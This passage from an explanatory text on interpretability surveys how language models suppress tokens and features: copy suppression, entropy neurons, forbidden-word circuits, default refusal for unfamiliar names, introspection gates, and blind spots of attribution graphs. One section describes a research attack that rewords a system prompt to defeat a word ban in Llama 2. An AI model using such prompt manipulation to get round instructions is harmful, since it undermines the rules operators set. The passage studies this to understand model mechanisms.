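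The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure exactly what the features do or why they are so common. The "rabbit" feature also promotes the tokens "ra" and "bit", which together spell "rabbit", so it might affect how the model splits the word into tokens as well as the model's confidence in the word.

Individual neurons show a similar pattern. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points. In all five, neurons that promote a specific group of tokens become more common after about halfway through the network. At the very end, neurons that suppress a specific group suddenly become much more common. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

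Some neurons lower the probability of a particular group of tokens, such as years or tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. These neurons are far more active when the next token actually belongs to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think the neurons activate when such a token is plausible but not certain. A group such as years often has several promoting and several suppressing neurons, so the researchers suggest that the model combines many imperfect estimates into a more reliable one.

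That would also explain why a feature that lowers the probability of "Austin" activates just before "Austin". The feature could be one of several adjustments that bring the final probability to the right level, rather than evidence against Austin.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons reduce confidence without acting against any particular token. Before GPT-2 calculates its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, σ. Ignoring constants, the logits are

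z = W_U x / σ(x)

where x is the final stream after subtracting its mean and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Suppose a neuron adds a large vector v that W_U almost ignores, so that W_U v ≈ 0. The vector adds almost nothing to any logit, but it increases σ, so all the logits shrink towards zero.

In the earlier example with logits of 3, 2 and 0, doubling σ would change them to 1.5, 1 and 0. The top token's probability would fall from 0.71 to 0.55, but the tokens would stay in the same order. The output's entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread across the tokens, would rise. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call these entropy neurons.

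Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this mechanism. They fixed neurons at their average activation and measured the change in loss, first letting σ change and then holding it constant. Holding σ constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. These six write almost entirely to about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions, which the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The team found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

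Entropy neurons can strongly influence a probability while appearing to have almost no effect on the logits. Attribution graphs can't show this influence because they freeze the scaling factor at its value on the prompt.

### Do these parts regulate confidence?

A part of a model that regulates confidence should raise the loss slightly when the model is right and lower it much more when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern for one entropy neuron in GPT-2 small's last layer. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose where it had confidently predicted the wrong token.

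Another experiment showed the model 100-token passages twice in a row. During the repeat, the model can predict each token very confidently using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Limiting the same neuron to its average activation from the first pass reduced the output's entropy by up to 70%. Disabling one of the induction heads made the neuron less active, so the neuron appears to respond to copying and offset some of the confidence that copying creates.

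The evidence for copy suppression is weaker. L10H7 raises the output's entropy and reduces a measure of overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. But lowering the logit of a leading token will usually make the output less confident, regardless of why the head formed. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on confidence may be incidental. Lindsey and colleagues report no test comparing how the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect right and wrong predictions.

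Stolfo and colleagues describe "token frequency neurons", which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs. One of these neurons in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. On average, the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so the neuron brings the model's output closer to the actual token frequencies. The neuron also reduces the model's confidence.

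Models can work without entropy neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the division by σ from GPT-2 models of all four sizes, one block at a time, and trained the models briefly after each removal. This made the entropy neurons inactive. On a filtered set of varied texts, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. Longer training didn't close the gap. The loss of the entropy neurons may account for part of the gap, but the extra training could also have caused other parts of the models to take over their function.

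*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concluded that entropy neurons can't explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they were trained from, because it found that the two kinds of model have mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. However, that comparison covers the neurons' output weights, and the same neurons could still be more active in one model than in the other.

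### Forbidding a word

Copy suppression in GPT-2 small is fairly simple to describe, and one head does much of it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the group that studied indirect objects) found a much more complicated mechanism when they told a chat model not to use a word.

Researchers instructed Llama 2 7B to answer truthfully with a single word but never to say one forbidden word, then asked it to complete a fact such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The forbidden word was sometimes the correct answer, "California", and sometimes another word, such as "Florida". On average, forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding another word. The researchers had selected facts the model knew and prompts on which the ban had a strong effect, so the result doesn't show how reliably the model obeys in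 general.

To locate the suppression, they divided the model's final residual stream into 1,057 contributions: one from the original token vector, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from MLP layers. They took a prompt that forbade a word other than the correct answer and replaced one contribution at a time with its counterpart from a prompt that forbade the correct answer. They then ranked the contributions by how much each replacement lowered the correct answer's odds. Replacing the top 35 together, from 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, reproduced the full effect. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 needed 36 and 34 replacements, respectively.

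The model usually replaced the forbidden answer with the next most likely answer that wasn't a variant of it. If the top tokens were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" typically produced "Tennis". We would expect this if the heads lower the logits of the correct answer and its variants and leave the other logits roughly unchanged.

The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word an average of 20% of their attention, compared with 0.9% for other heads, and their OV circuits tended to lower the token they attended to. But the most important head gave the forbidden word 57% of its attention, while another of the top 12 gave it only 0.04%. A third head attended to the forbidden word much more than the second and had a more suppressive OV circuit, yet it wasn't among the 35. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain why even one suppressing head attended where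 it did.

The researchers also found that one head tended to attend to "California" even when a different word was forbidden, and they used this to design an attack on the model. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model completed a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge with "California" 96.3% of the time. Changing "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California" lowered the probability of "California" to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer.

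Restoring the most important suppressing head to its output from the original prompt raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. Restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and also restoring the top four MLP layers raised it to 94.3%. The attack therefore works mainly through the parts that normally enforce the ban. It also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers found no version that worked on the largest model, but they had studied its heads in less detail.

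Wang and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 enforces the ban with messy heuristics, and that even simple behaviours may have no simple explanation inside a model. They also consider the less pessimistic possibilities that more capable models have cleaner mechanisms, or that whole heads and layers are the wrong units for describing Llama 2's. The attack gives some reason for optimism, since studying a single head was enough to predict a strange failure of the whole model.

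### Suppression in newer models

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct avoids words it is told not to use, with 2,500 prompts and 40,000 sampled answers. The model broke the rule more often when the forbidden word would have been a more likely answer without the ban. It used the word in 5% of samples when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

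In this second group, Rana compared prompts on which the model's most likely answer obeyed the ban with prompts on which it didn't. The ban lowered the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the successes and 0.19 in the failures. Some difference is inevitable, because a failure by definition leaves the word with a high probability. The model's attention to the word was almost the same in both cases, so the failures didn't happen simply because the model missed the instruction.

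Successes and failures diverged in the last six layers, 22 to 27. In the final layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The MLP's effect differed much more, raising the logit by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Without the ban, the word's probability had risen almost identically in both groups. A successful ban may therefore work largely by making the MLPs promote the word less, rather than by making attention heads suppress it.

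Models also have to avoid an obvious answer when a prompt contains a negation. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), attention in the middle layers only weakly lowers the probability of tokens related to the negated word, such as "Europeans" when the prompt rules out Europe. Models rely more on building a representation of what the negated phrase does refer to.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found a head in Gemma 3 12B that contributes to suppression. In one example, negation changed the model's answer from "Red" to "Blue". The change in this head's output lowered "Red" and its variants but promoted words related to black, so other parts of the model must have supplied "Blue". Across the test prompts, partly undoing negation's effect on this head raised the original answer's probability by about 14% in relative terms, a modest effect for a single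 head.

Attention heads that only suppress tokens may be unusual. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied how models list several correct answers to a question, which requires recalling new answers and not repeating earlier ones. Most attention heads contributed moderately to both tasks, promoting some tokens and suppressing others.

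## Default responses that other features switch off

Copy suppression lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers have promoted. Features can also suppress one another well before the logits, which lets a model respond to the absence of something in its input. A default circuit is a pathway that produces a response throughout a whole class of contexts unless evidence for a different response activates features that suppress it.

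Suppose a feature gets a steady positive input b from the general context and a total negative input s from features that represent the evidence. If its threshold is zero, its activation is

d = max(0, b − s)

A default feature is active unless strong evidence switches it off. Such a feature could detect unfamiliar names, which would be hard to detect directly because they have little in common except that the model learned almost nothing about them.

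### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." The model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person. But when they removed the chat format and gave the model only "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable prediction of the text, since such a sentence almost always continues with a sport. Companies train chat models not to guess like this, so the researchers looked for the circuit that prevents it.

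The attribution graph for the first word of the model's apology contains two competing pathways. In one, features related to sports activate features that promote the names of sports. In the other, "can't answer" features promote the opening of "I apologize". These features are active in texts where an AI assistant questions the premise of a question or says that it lacks information. On this prompt, the second pathway has the stronger effect, so the model apologizes.

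The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active on almost any chat-format prompt, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default whenever the model starts to answer someone. A group of "unknown name" features activates them further. The "unknown name" features get their input from the words "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, so they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

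Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". This time, the researchers traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features instead of those to the answer. They knew which features to examine because the Batkin prompt had activated them. On the Jordan prompt, these features were all inactive or less active. Features related to Michael Jordan had activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which had negative edges to the "can't answer" features. Known-entity features can also suppress the "unknown name" features, which otherwise support refusing.

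### Interventions in both directions

If this account is right, artificially increasing the "known entity" and "known answer" features should make the model answer the question about Batkin. Increasing them weakened the "can't answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. The pathway for naming a sport was already active in the original run, so this looks like a competing response taking over once the leading one weakens. The test of competition is imperfect, because the "known answer" features might also promote answering in some other way.

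When the researchers did the reverse and suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These words suggest uncertainty, but they differ from the apology the model gave when the prompt named Batkin.

In one experiment, artificially raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt unexpectedly did not make the model refuse. An invented example shows how this could happen even if the proposed circuit is correct. Let k be the activation of the known-entity features. The chat format adds 2 to the input of the "can't answer" features, the "unknown name" features add their own activation, and the known-entity features subtract k. The "unknown name" features normally have an activation of max(0, 2 − k).

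| Prompt | Known entity (k) | Unknown name | Input to "can't answer" | Activation of "can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 0 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 0 = 4 | 4 |
| Jordan | 5 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 5 = −3 | 0 |
| Jordan, with "unknown name" forced to 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 5 = −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the known-entity features are still strong enough to keep the "can't answer" features inactive. The real experiment could also have failed because the "unknown name" features matter less than the graph suggests. Forcing the "unknown name" features up while forcing the known-entity features down to an intermediate level would help distinguish these explanations.

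As in the "DAG" experiments, the interventions had to be quite strong to have interesting effects, which again suggests that the researchers found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name and an unknown answer

The circuit should go wrong if the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found what looks like an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model said it could not confidently name one.

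The Batson prompt worked much like the Batkin prompt. Features for the assistant's role and two features for unknown names activated the "can't answer" features, and none of the "known answer" features were active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model invented a paper, and the effect grew as they increased the activation.

Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly. They suppressed both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially reduced the activity of the known-entity and known-answer features, both suppressed groups became more active, and eventually the model refused. In the invented example, a known-entity activation of 2.5, half of Jordan's, would be enough to turn off both groups.

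The circuit probably uses recognition of a name as a stand-in for knowledge of the answer. This usually works, because a model that has often seen a name tends to have learned something about the person. Once the default refusal is off, the model produces the most plausible answer it can, and a famous paper on deep learning is a plausible guess for Karpathy. But this evidence comes from one prompt, and the refusal appeared only after a strong intervention.

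A model's activations can distinguish famous names from invented ones even when the model is too small to answer questions about the famous ones reliably. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented people and places. A simple classifier that read the models' activations before they answered could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet the four models, from smallest to largest, answered correctly every time for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes. Accepting incomplete answers raised these numbers to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

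Brzezinka also counted only two refusals in these models' 2,520 answers about athletes, even though two-thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented people. The models contained the information needed to switch a default refusal on or off, but they seem to have had no such default, or only a very weak one.

Models sometimes hallucinate even when the correct answer is available to them. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16–47% of hallucinations by the chat-trained versions, the correct answer had substantial probability when the model started to give a wrong one. This share rose with model size. These errors come from how the model chose between answers, though a better refusal circuit might hide them.

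### Known and unknown entities in open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found features for known and unknown entities in the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group but not the other, and kept those that separated the groups well for all four types of entity.

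The best "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". The best "known" feature was active on the real versions. Both features came from the middle layers.

To test the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues added a large multiple of each feature's output vector to the residual stream. Adding the "unknown" vector made the model refuse almost every question about unknown entities. Adding the "known" vector slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent a birth date for a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Changing the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction made refusals much rarer. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

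The researchers found these features with dictionaries trained on the base model, before it had learned to refuse as a chat assistant. Chat training may therefore have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal. Unlike these experiments, the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku show that refusal is on by default and that the "known" feature suppresses the "unknown" one.

Certain attention heads retrieve facts about an entity by attending to the last token of its name, and they attend more to known entities. Adding the "unknown" vector at that token reduced this attention even for known entities. So an "unknown" signal may both promote a refusal and make an answer harder to retrieve. Attribution graphs can't show the effect on attention because they hold attention patterns fixed.

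Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in the chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B, that may be closer to what the Karpathy question requires. It is active in text about undisclosed or unknown information, and it was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. Comparing its activity before a random wrong answer and a random right one would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is useful but far from reliable.

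The strength of the interventions is a problem here too. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" vector raised the share of questions that Gemma 2 2B declined to answer from 33% to 79%. They then changed the "unknown" feature only at the last token of each entity's name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it to the level reached in the original experiment, beyond any value it had without intervention, raised the rate by 12 points.

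Che and Li also matched questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones and copied a feature's value from one to the other. Gemma 2 2B declined the unknown questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the "unknown" feature's value into the known questions reproduced 12% of this difference, and copying the "known" feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. The test can detect large effects. In Pythia 70M, copying a set of 147 features for verb agreement reproduced 95% of the model's shift in preference between singular and plural verbs.

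A single feature may capture too little of the signal, so Che and Li repeated the test with the direction from the average activations for known entities to the average activations for unknown ones.

| Model | Difference reproduced by making a known entity look unknown | Difference removed by making an unknown entity look known |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

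Familiarity matters in both models, but in different ways. In a simple default circuit, making an unknown name look familiar should switch off the refusal, but in Llama this mostly failed. Other parts of Llama may carry the same information and keep the refusal active when a researcher changes only one token in one layer. The Llama results don't contradict the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which involve groups of features rather than single ones, but nobody has reported a comparable test at normal activations for Haiku.

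### Recognising an unanswerable question

Familiarity with a name is only one reason to answer or decline, since some questions have no definite answer. *Abstention Geometry* (2026) compared how Llama 3.1 8B represents such questions with how it responds to them. The test used 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 were unanswerable because they were subjective, hypothetical, contradictory or about future events.

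A linear classifier could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, using the model's activations in layer 15 of 32, just before the answer. But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals had little to do with whether a question was answerable. A second classifier, trained to predict from the activations whether the model would correctly decline, reached at most 74.1% accuracy.

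For each question, the study also measured how far the activations lay along the direction that separates the two types, with higher values meaning "more answerable":

| Question | Response | Number of questions | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Declined | 641 | +1.56 |
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | +1.43 |
| Unanswerable | Declined | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |

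On average, the model represented the unanswerable questions it answered as slightly more unanswerable than the ones it declined. This is evidence against the idea that it answered so many because it represented them as borderline.

The results are only correlational. The unanswerable questions come from a different source than the answerable ones, so the classifier may partly have learned a difference in style or topic. Responding to a subjective or hypothetical question is also not always a mistake. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, judged whether each response was a refusal, and only 15 of its judgements were checked by hand. Still, if the classifier did detect answerability, the model represented it, but that representation had little effect on whether the model responded.

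*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) goes further by intervening on a similar signal. Models represented that a mathematical or programming task was impossible before they started to respond. The direction for impossibility was almost perpendicular to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. Moving the activations one way along the impossibility direction made the models more likely to point out that the task was impossible, and moving them the other way made this less likely. The study therefore describes a confident answer to an impossible task as a routing failure, in which the model represents the impossibility but the signal doesn't reach the part that would act on it.

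If hallucination is a refusal that failed to happen, a model wouldn't need a separate feature for making things up. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found no such feature in the dictionary of features it used. The refusal direction broke down into features for hedging, politeness and apology, and only one of these promoted the token that opens a refusal. This fits the account based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a dictionary can miss features, so failing to find one for making things up is weak evidence.

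### A default "No" in Gemma 3

A very different task has a circuit with much the same structure. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report on their own internal states by adding a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's residual stream and asking whether it detected an "injected thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. To answer "yes" before it has written anything about bread, a model must distinguish the altered state from its normal one, but Lindsey didn't establish how.

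Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the process in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. To get the vector for a concept, they took the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracted its average activations for 100 unrelated words. They injected the concept by adding four times this vector to the model's activations at layer 37. In the prompt, they told the model that half the trials would include an injection.

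Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injection in 38.2% of the trials that had one and in none of the trials without one. The detection rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts, including garlic, and zero for 63, including irony and silk. The false-positive rate of zero depends on the wording. The researchers numbered the trials from 1 to 10, and found that some higher numbers led the model to report injections that had not happened. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made it report apples.

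To find the circuit, Macar and colleagues looked for transcoder features that favoured "No" over "Yes" just before the answer, and selected the 200 with the largest effect, which they call "gates". Many gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. The same happens when the researchers subtract the concept's vector instead of adding it, so a plot of activation against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

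A feature that reads the residual stream directly can't behave this way, because a change that lowers its input in one direction raises it in the opposite direction. The model needs an intermediate step. Let t be the strength of an injection along some direction, positive or negative. One feature can respond to positive values, with activation max(0, t), and another to negative values, with activation max(0, −t). If both suppress a gate with equal weight w, the gate's activation is

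g = max(0, b − w·max(0, t) − w·max(0, −t)) = max(0, b − w·|t|)

This is highest when t is zero and falls on both sides.

The researchers found features that could switch off the gates, which they call "evidence carriers". Each becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction gets stronger, and has a negative effect on the gates. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, whereas the gates are mostly in layers 45 to 61.

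When Macar and colleagues injected a concept but reset the top gates to their activations from a run without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but set the gates to their activations from a run with an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" made no meaningful difference in either experiment, so the model seems to say "Yes" in this circuit mainly because its default "No" has been suppressed.

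The researchers also tested the first stage on the most influential gate, L45 F9959 (feature 9,959 in layer 45). When they injected a concept but reset all of this gate's evidence carriers to their normal activations, the gate's activation about doubled, from roughly 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Resetting only the top 5% of the carriers still raised it substantially.

Resetting the top-ranked carriers reduced the detection rate only modestly, as one might expect if each contributes a tiny part of the evidence. It also raised the gate's activation for concepts the model never detected, such as monuments. The carriers were therefore suppressing the gate for these concepts, but probably not enough for detection. In the Karpathy error, by contrast, weak evidence suppressed the default when it should have stayed on. Across all concepts, the activation of L45 F9959 was only weakly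 correlated with detection (r = −0.23), so this one gate doesn't determine the answer.

Other parts of the network identify the concept. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer so that the model only had to name the concept, resetting the gates had a smaller effect, reducing the success rate from 57.7% to 46.2%. A model can therefore contain usable information about an injected concept and still answer that nothing was injected.

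### Where the default "No" comes from

The base version of Gemma3-27B, which has had no chat training, reported an injection about 40% of the time when there was one and 42.3% of the time when there wasn't. Its detection rate was about the same as the chat model's, but its answers didn't distinguish between the two cases. L45 F9959 also showed a much weaker upside-down V in the base model. Chat training seems to have given the model a reliable default answer of "No", which an injection can override.

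To find out which stage of training matters, Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B because its developers have released versions from each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers tested the released models and also trained the supervised version themselves on 5,000 preference pairs.

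| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released model after DPO | +9.8 |
| Own DPO training | +14.4 |
| Own DPO training with preferences randomly swapped | +0.6 |
| Own DPO training with all preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Own supervised training on the preferred responses only | −13.5 |

A negative value means the model reported injections more often when there were none. The comparison between preferred and rejected responses seems to matter, because training on the preferred responses alone didn't help. The subject of the pairs mattered much less, since training on pairs about only mathematics or only code also produced some real detection.

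The claim that preference training creates the gates is an inference, because the evidence for the gates comes from Gemma and most of the evidence about training stages comes from OLMo. When the researchers applied their own DPO training to the base version of Gemma, the difference between the two rates was at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's chat version. They did not work out how training builds the circuit. The circuit's normal function is also unclear, because nobody injects vectors into a model in ordinary use.

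### A double negative in the choice of language

When Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the language of a word, the features that suppress the default can themselves be suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts shared much of their structure. Features for opposites combined with features for smallness to activate "say large" features, most of which were active in all three languages. Features that respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language helped select the word.

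English seems to be the default output. The shared "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model relies more on additional features that promote words in that language.

One such feature promotes words for "large" in French and other Romance languages and lowers the logits of such words in other languages, especially English. English quotation-mark features suppress it, and one of them has its strongest negative edge to this feature. Suppressing it removes its support for the French word and its suppression of the English one. The quotation-mark features have only weak and mixed direct effects on the English "say large" features, so they favour English mostly by suppressing the Romance-language feature.

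Multiplying the signs of the edges along the path gives the direction of the effect. Suppose the Romance-language feature would have an activation of 2 without the English quotation mark, and each unit of activation lowers the logit of "large" by 0.5. If the quotation-mark feature reduces that activation to 0.5, the logit rises by 0.75, even though both edges on the path are negative.

The researchers also replaced the early features that track the prompt's language with those for another language. The model then answered in the new language and kept the meaning. This confirms that these features control the output language, but it doesn't isolate the double-negative path, because the replacement changes all of their effects at once.

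## What a trace leaves out

Researchers knew to look for Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features on the Michael Jordan prompt only because the Michael Batkin prompt had activated them. A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would have omitted any of these features that were fully suppressed. Attribution graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to one word and not another, and they can't explain anything the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

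### Silent features

Circuit tracing is practical because only a few hundred of the dictionary's features are active on a typical token, and the graph includes only those. Ameisen and colleagues point out that leaving out the inactive features assumes they play no part in the output.

Suppression can violate the assumption in two ways. A feature that others have switched off disappears from the graph, as F did in the invented graph when Q rose to 4.0. An inactive suppressor is also absent. On the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features were active partly because no known-entity features suppressed them. The graph shows what activated them, but not which suppressors were inactive.

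In image classifiers, too, an ordinary attribution can show inhibition only from things present in the input. *What is Missing?* (2026), which studies neurons that respond to the absence of something, addresses this by calculating attributions for the same target on images of other classes. If one of those images contains the inhibiting concept, the concept gets a negative score.

Paired prompts are a similar remedy for language models. A researcher writes two prompts that differ in one important respect, such as whether a name is famous or invented, and examines every feature that is active on at least one of them. If a feature is active only on the first prompt, the researcher can add it to the second prompt's graph and see which inputs suppressed it.

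Ameisen and colleagues expect paired prompts to be central to many future analyses, but choosing a second prompt requires some idea of what the model might have done instead. This loses one advantage of attribution graphs, which is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis.

Comparing pairs of prompts can also turn up irrelevant differences, because dictionaries often split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A feature may therefore be inactive on one prompt of a pair only because a similar feature plays the same role there.

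Ameisen and colleagues also suggest finding silent features without a second prompt, by switching off active features one at a time and recording which silent features become active. These features would be "one ablation away" from activity, where "ablation" means setting a feature to zero. In the invented graph, F is one ablation away when Q is 4.0, because setting Q to zero lets F rise to 1.8.

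This search would miss any feature that has more than one suppressor strong enough to silence it alone. Suppose P still adds 1.8 to F's input, but two suppressors subtract 2.0 each. F's input is −2.2, and removing either suppressor only raises it to −0.2, so F stays silent. Several known-entity features were active on the Jordan prompt, so this could easily happen in practice. Removing whole groups of similar features might help, but someone would first have to choose the groups. The search would also find many features that could become active but wouldn't affect the answer, so each candidate would need a further test.

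### Why averages over many prompts miss suppression

A connection between two features exists whether or not the features are active, so it might seem better to study connections across all prompts at once. This is partly possible. When one feature affects another at the same token position directly through the residual stream, the virtual weight between them is the same on every prompt. (Effects that pass through attention heads also depend on where the heads attend.)

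Interference makes the weights between features hard to interpret. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model, many had no clear relation to games.

To filter out such connections, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source feature i and a target feature j, it is

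TWERA_ij = (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]) · V_ij

V_ij is the virtual weight, a_i and a_j are the two activations, and E is an average over a large amount of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight given to tokens on which the target is more active. With this ranking, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so E[a_i a_j] and the TWERA are both zero. Suppose, for example, that feature F has a threshold of zero. Feature P activates F, feature S silences it, and feature U comes from unrelated texts. When active, P has an activation of 2, while S and U each have an activation of 1.

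| Source | Virtual weight to F | When the source is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1 | F has an activation of 2, unless S is also active | +2 |
| S | −3 | F is silent, although P is active | 0 |
| U | −3 | F is silent, and would be without U | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes U, whose weight is only interference, but it also removes S, because neither is ever active together with F. If S only weakened F, the two would sometimes be active together and S would keep a negative score. The measure therefore works worst for the most effective suppressors. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it handles inhibition poorly. They also found that some connections with extremely small virtual weights got high scores, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together.

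Another way to reduce interference is to study a narrow set of prompts. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept the original weights but included only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. This filter could keep both a suppressor and its target even if they are never active on the same sum, as long as each is active on enough sums. It would work like a large collection of paired prompts, so it would also depend on choosing prompts with the right contrasts.

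### Attention without reasons

Because researchers freeze the attention patterns, a graph can't show why a head attended to a particular word. Sometimes the reason it did is the most important part of the computation.

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for the first "Sally" have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the logit. The graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word had occurred earlier. Earlier research on induction heads in small attention-only models explained such repetition better. One head marks "Sally" as following "Aunt", and when "Aunt" appears again, a later head attends to the marked word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

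The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, offering 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. According to the graph, the model chose B because of features on the letter B in the question, but this doesn't explain why it chose B over A or C. The researchers also found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the graph didn't show how they directed attention to B.

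Frozen attention can also make a word look irrelevant. In the "DAG" graph, "National" has almost no influence, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. A head calculates a score for each earlier position before the softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If x_q is the residual stream at the position that attends (the query) and x_k is the stream at the position it might attend to (the key), the score is proportional to

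s = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

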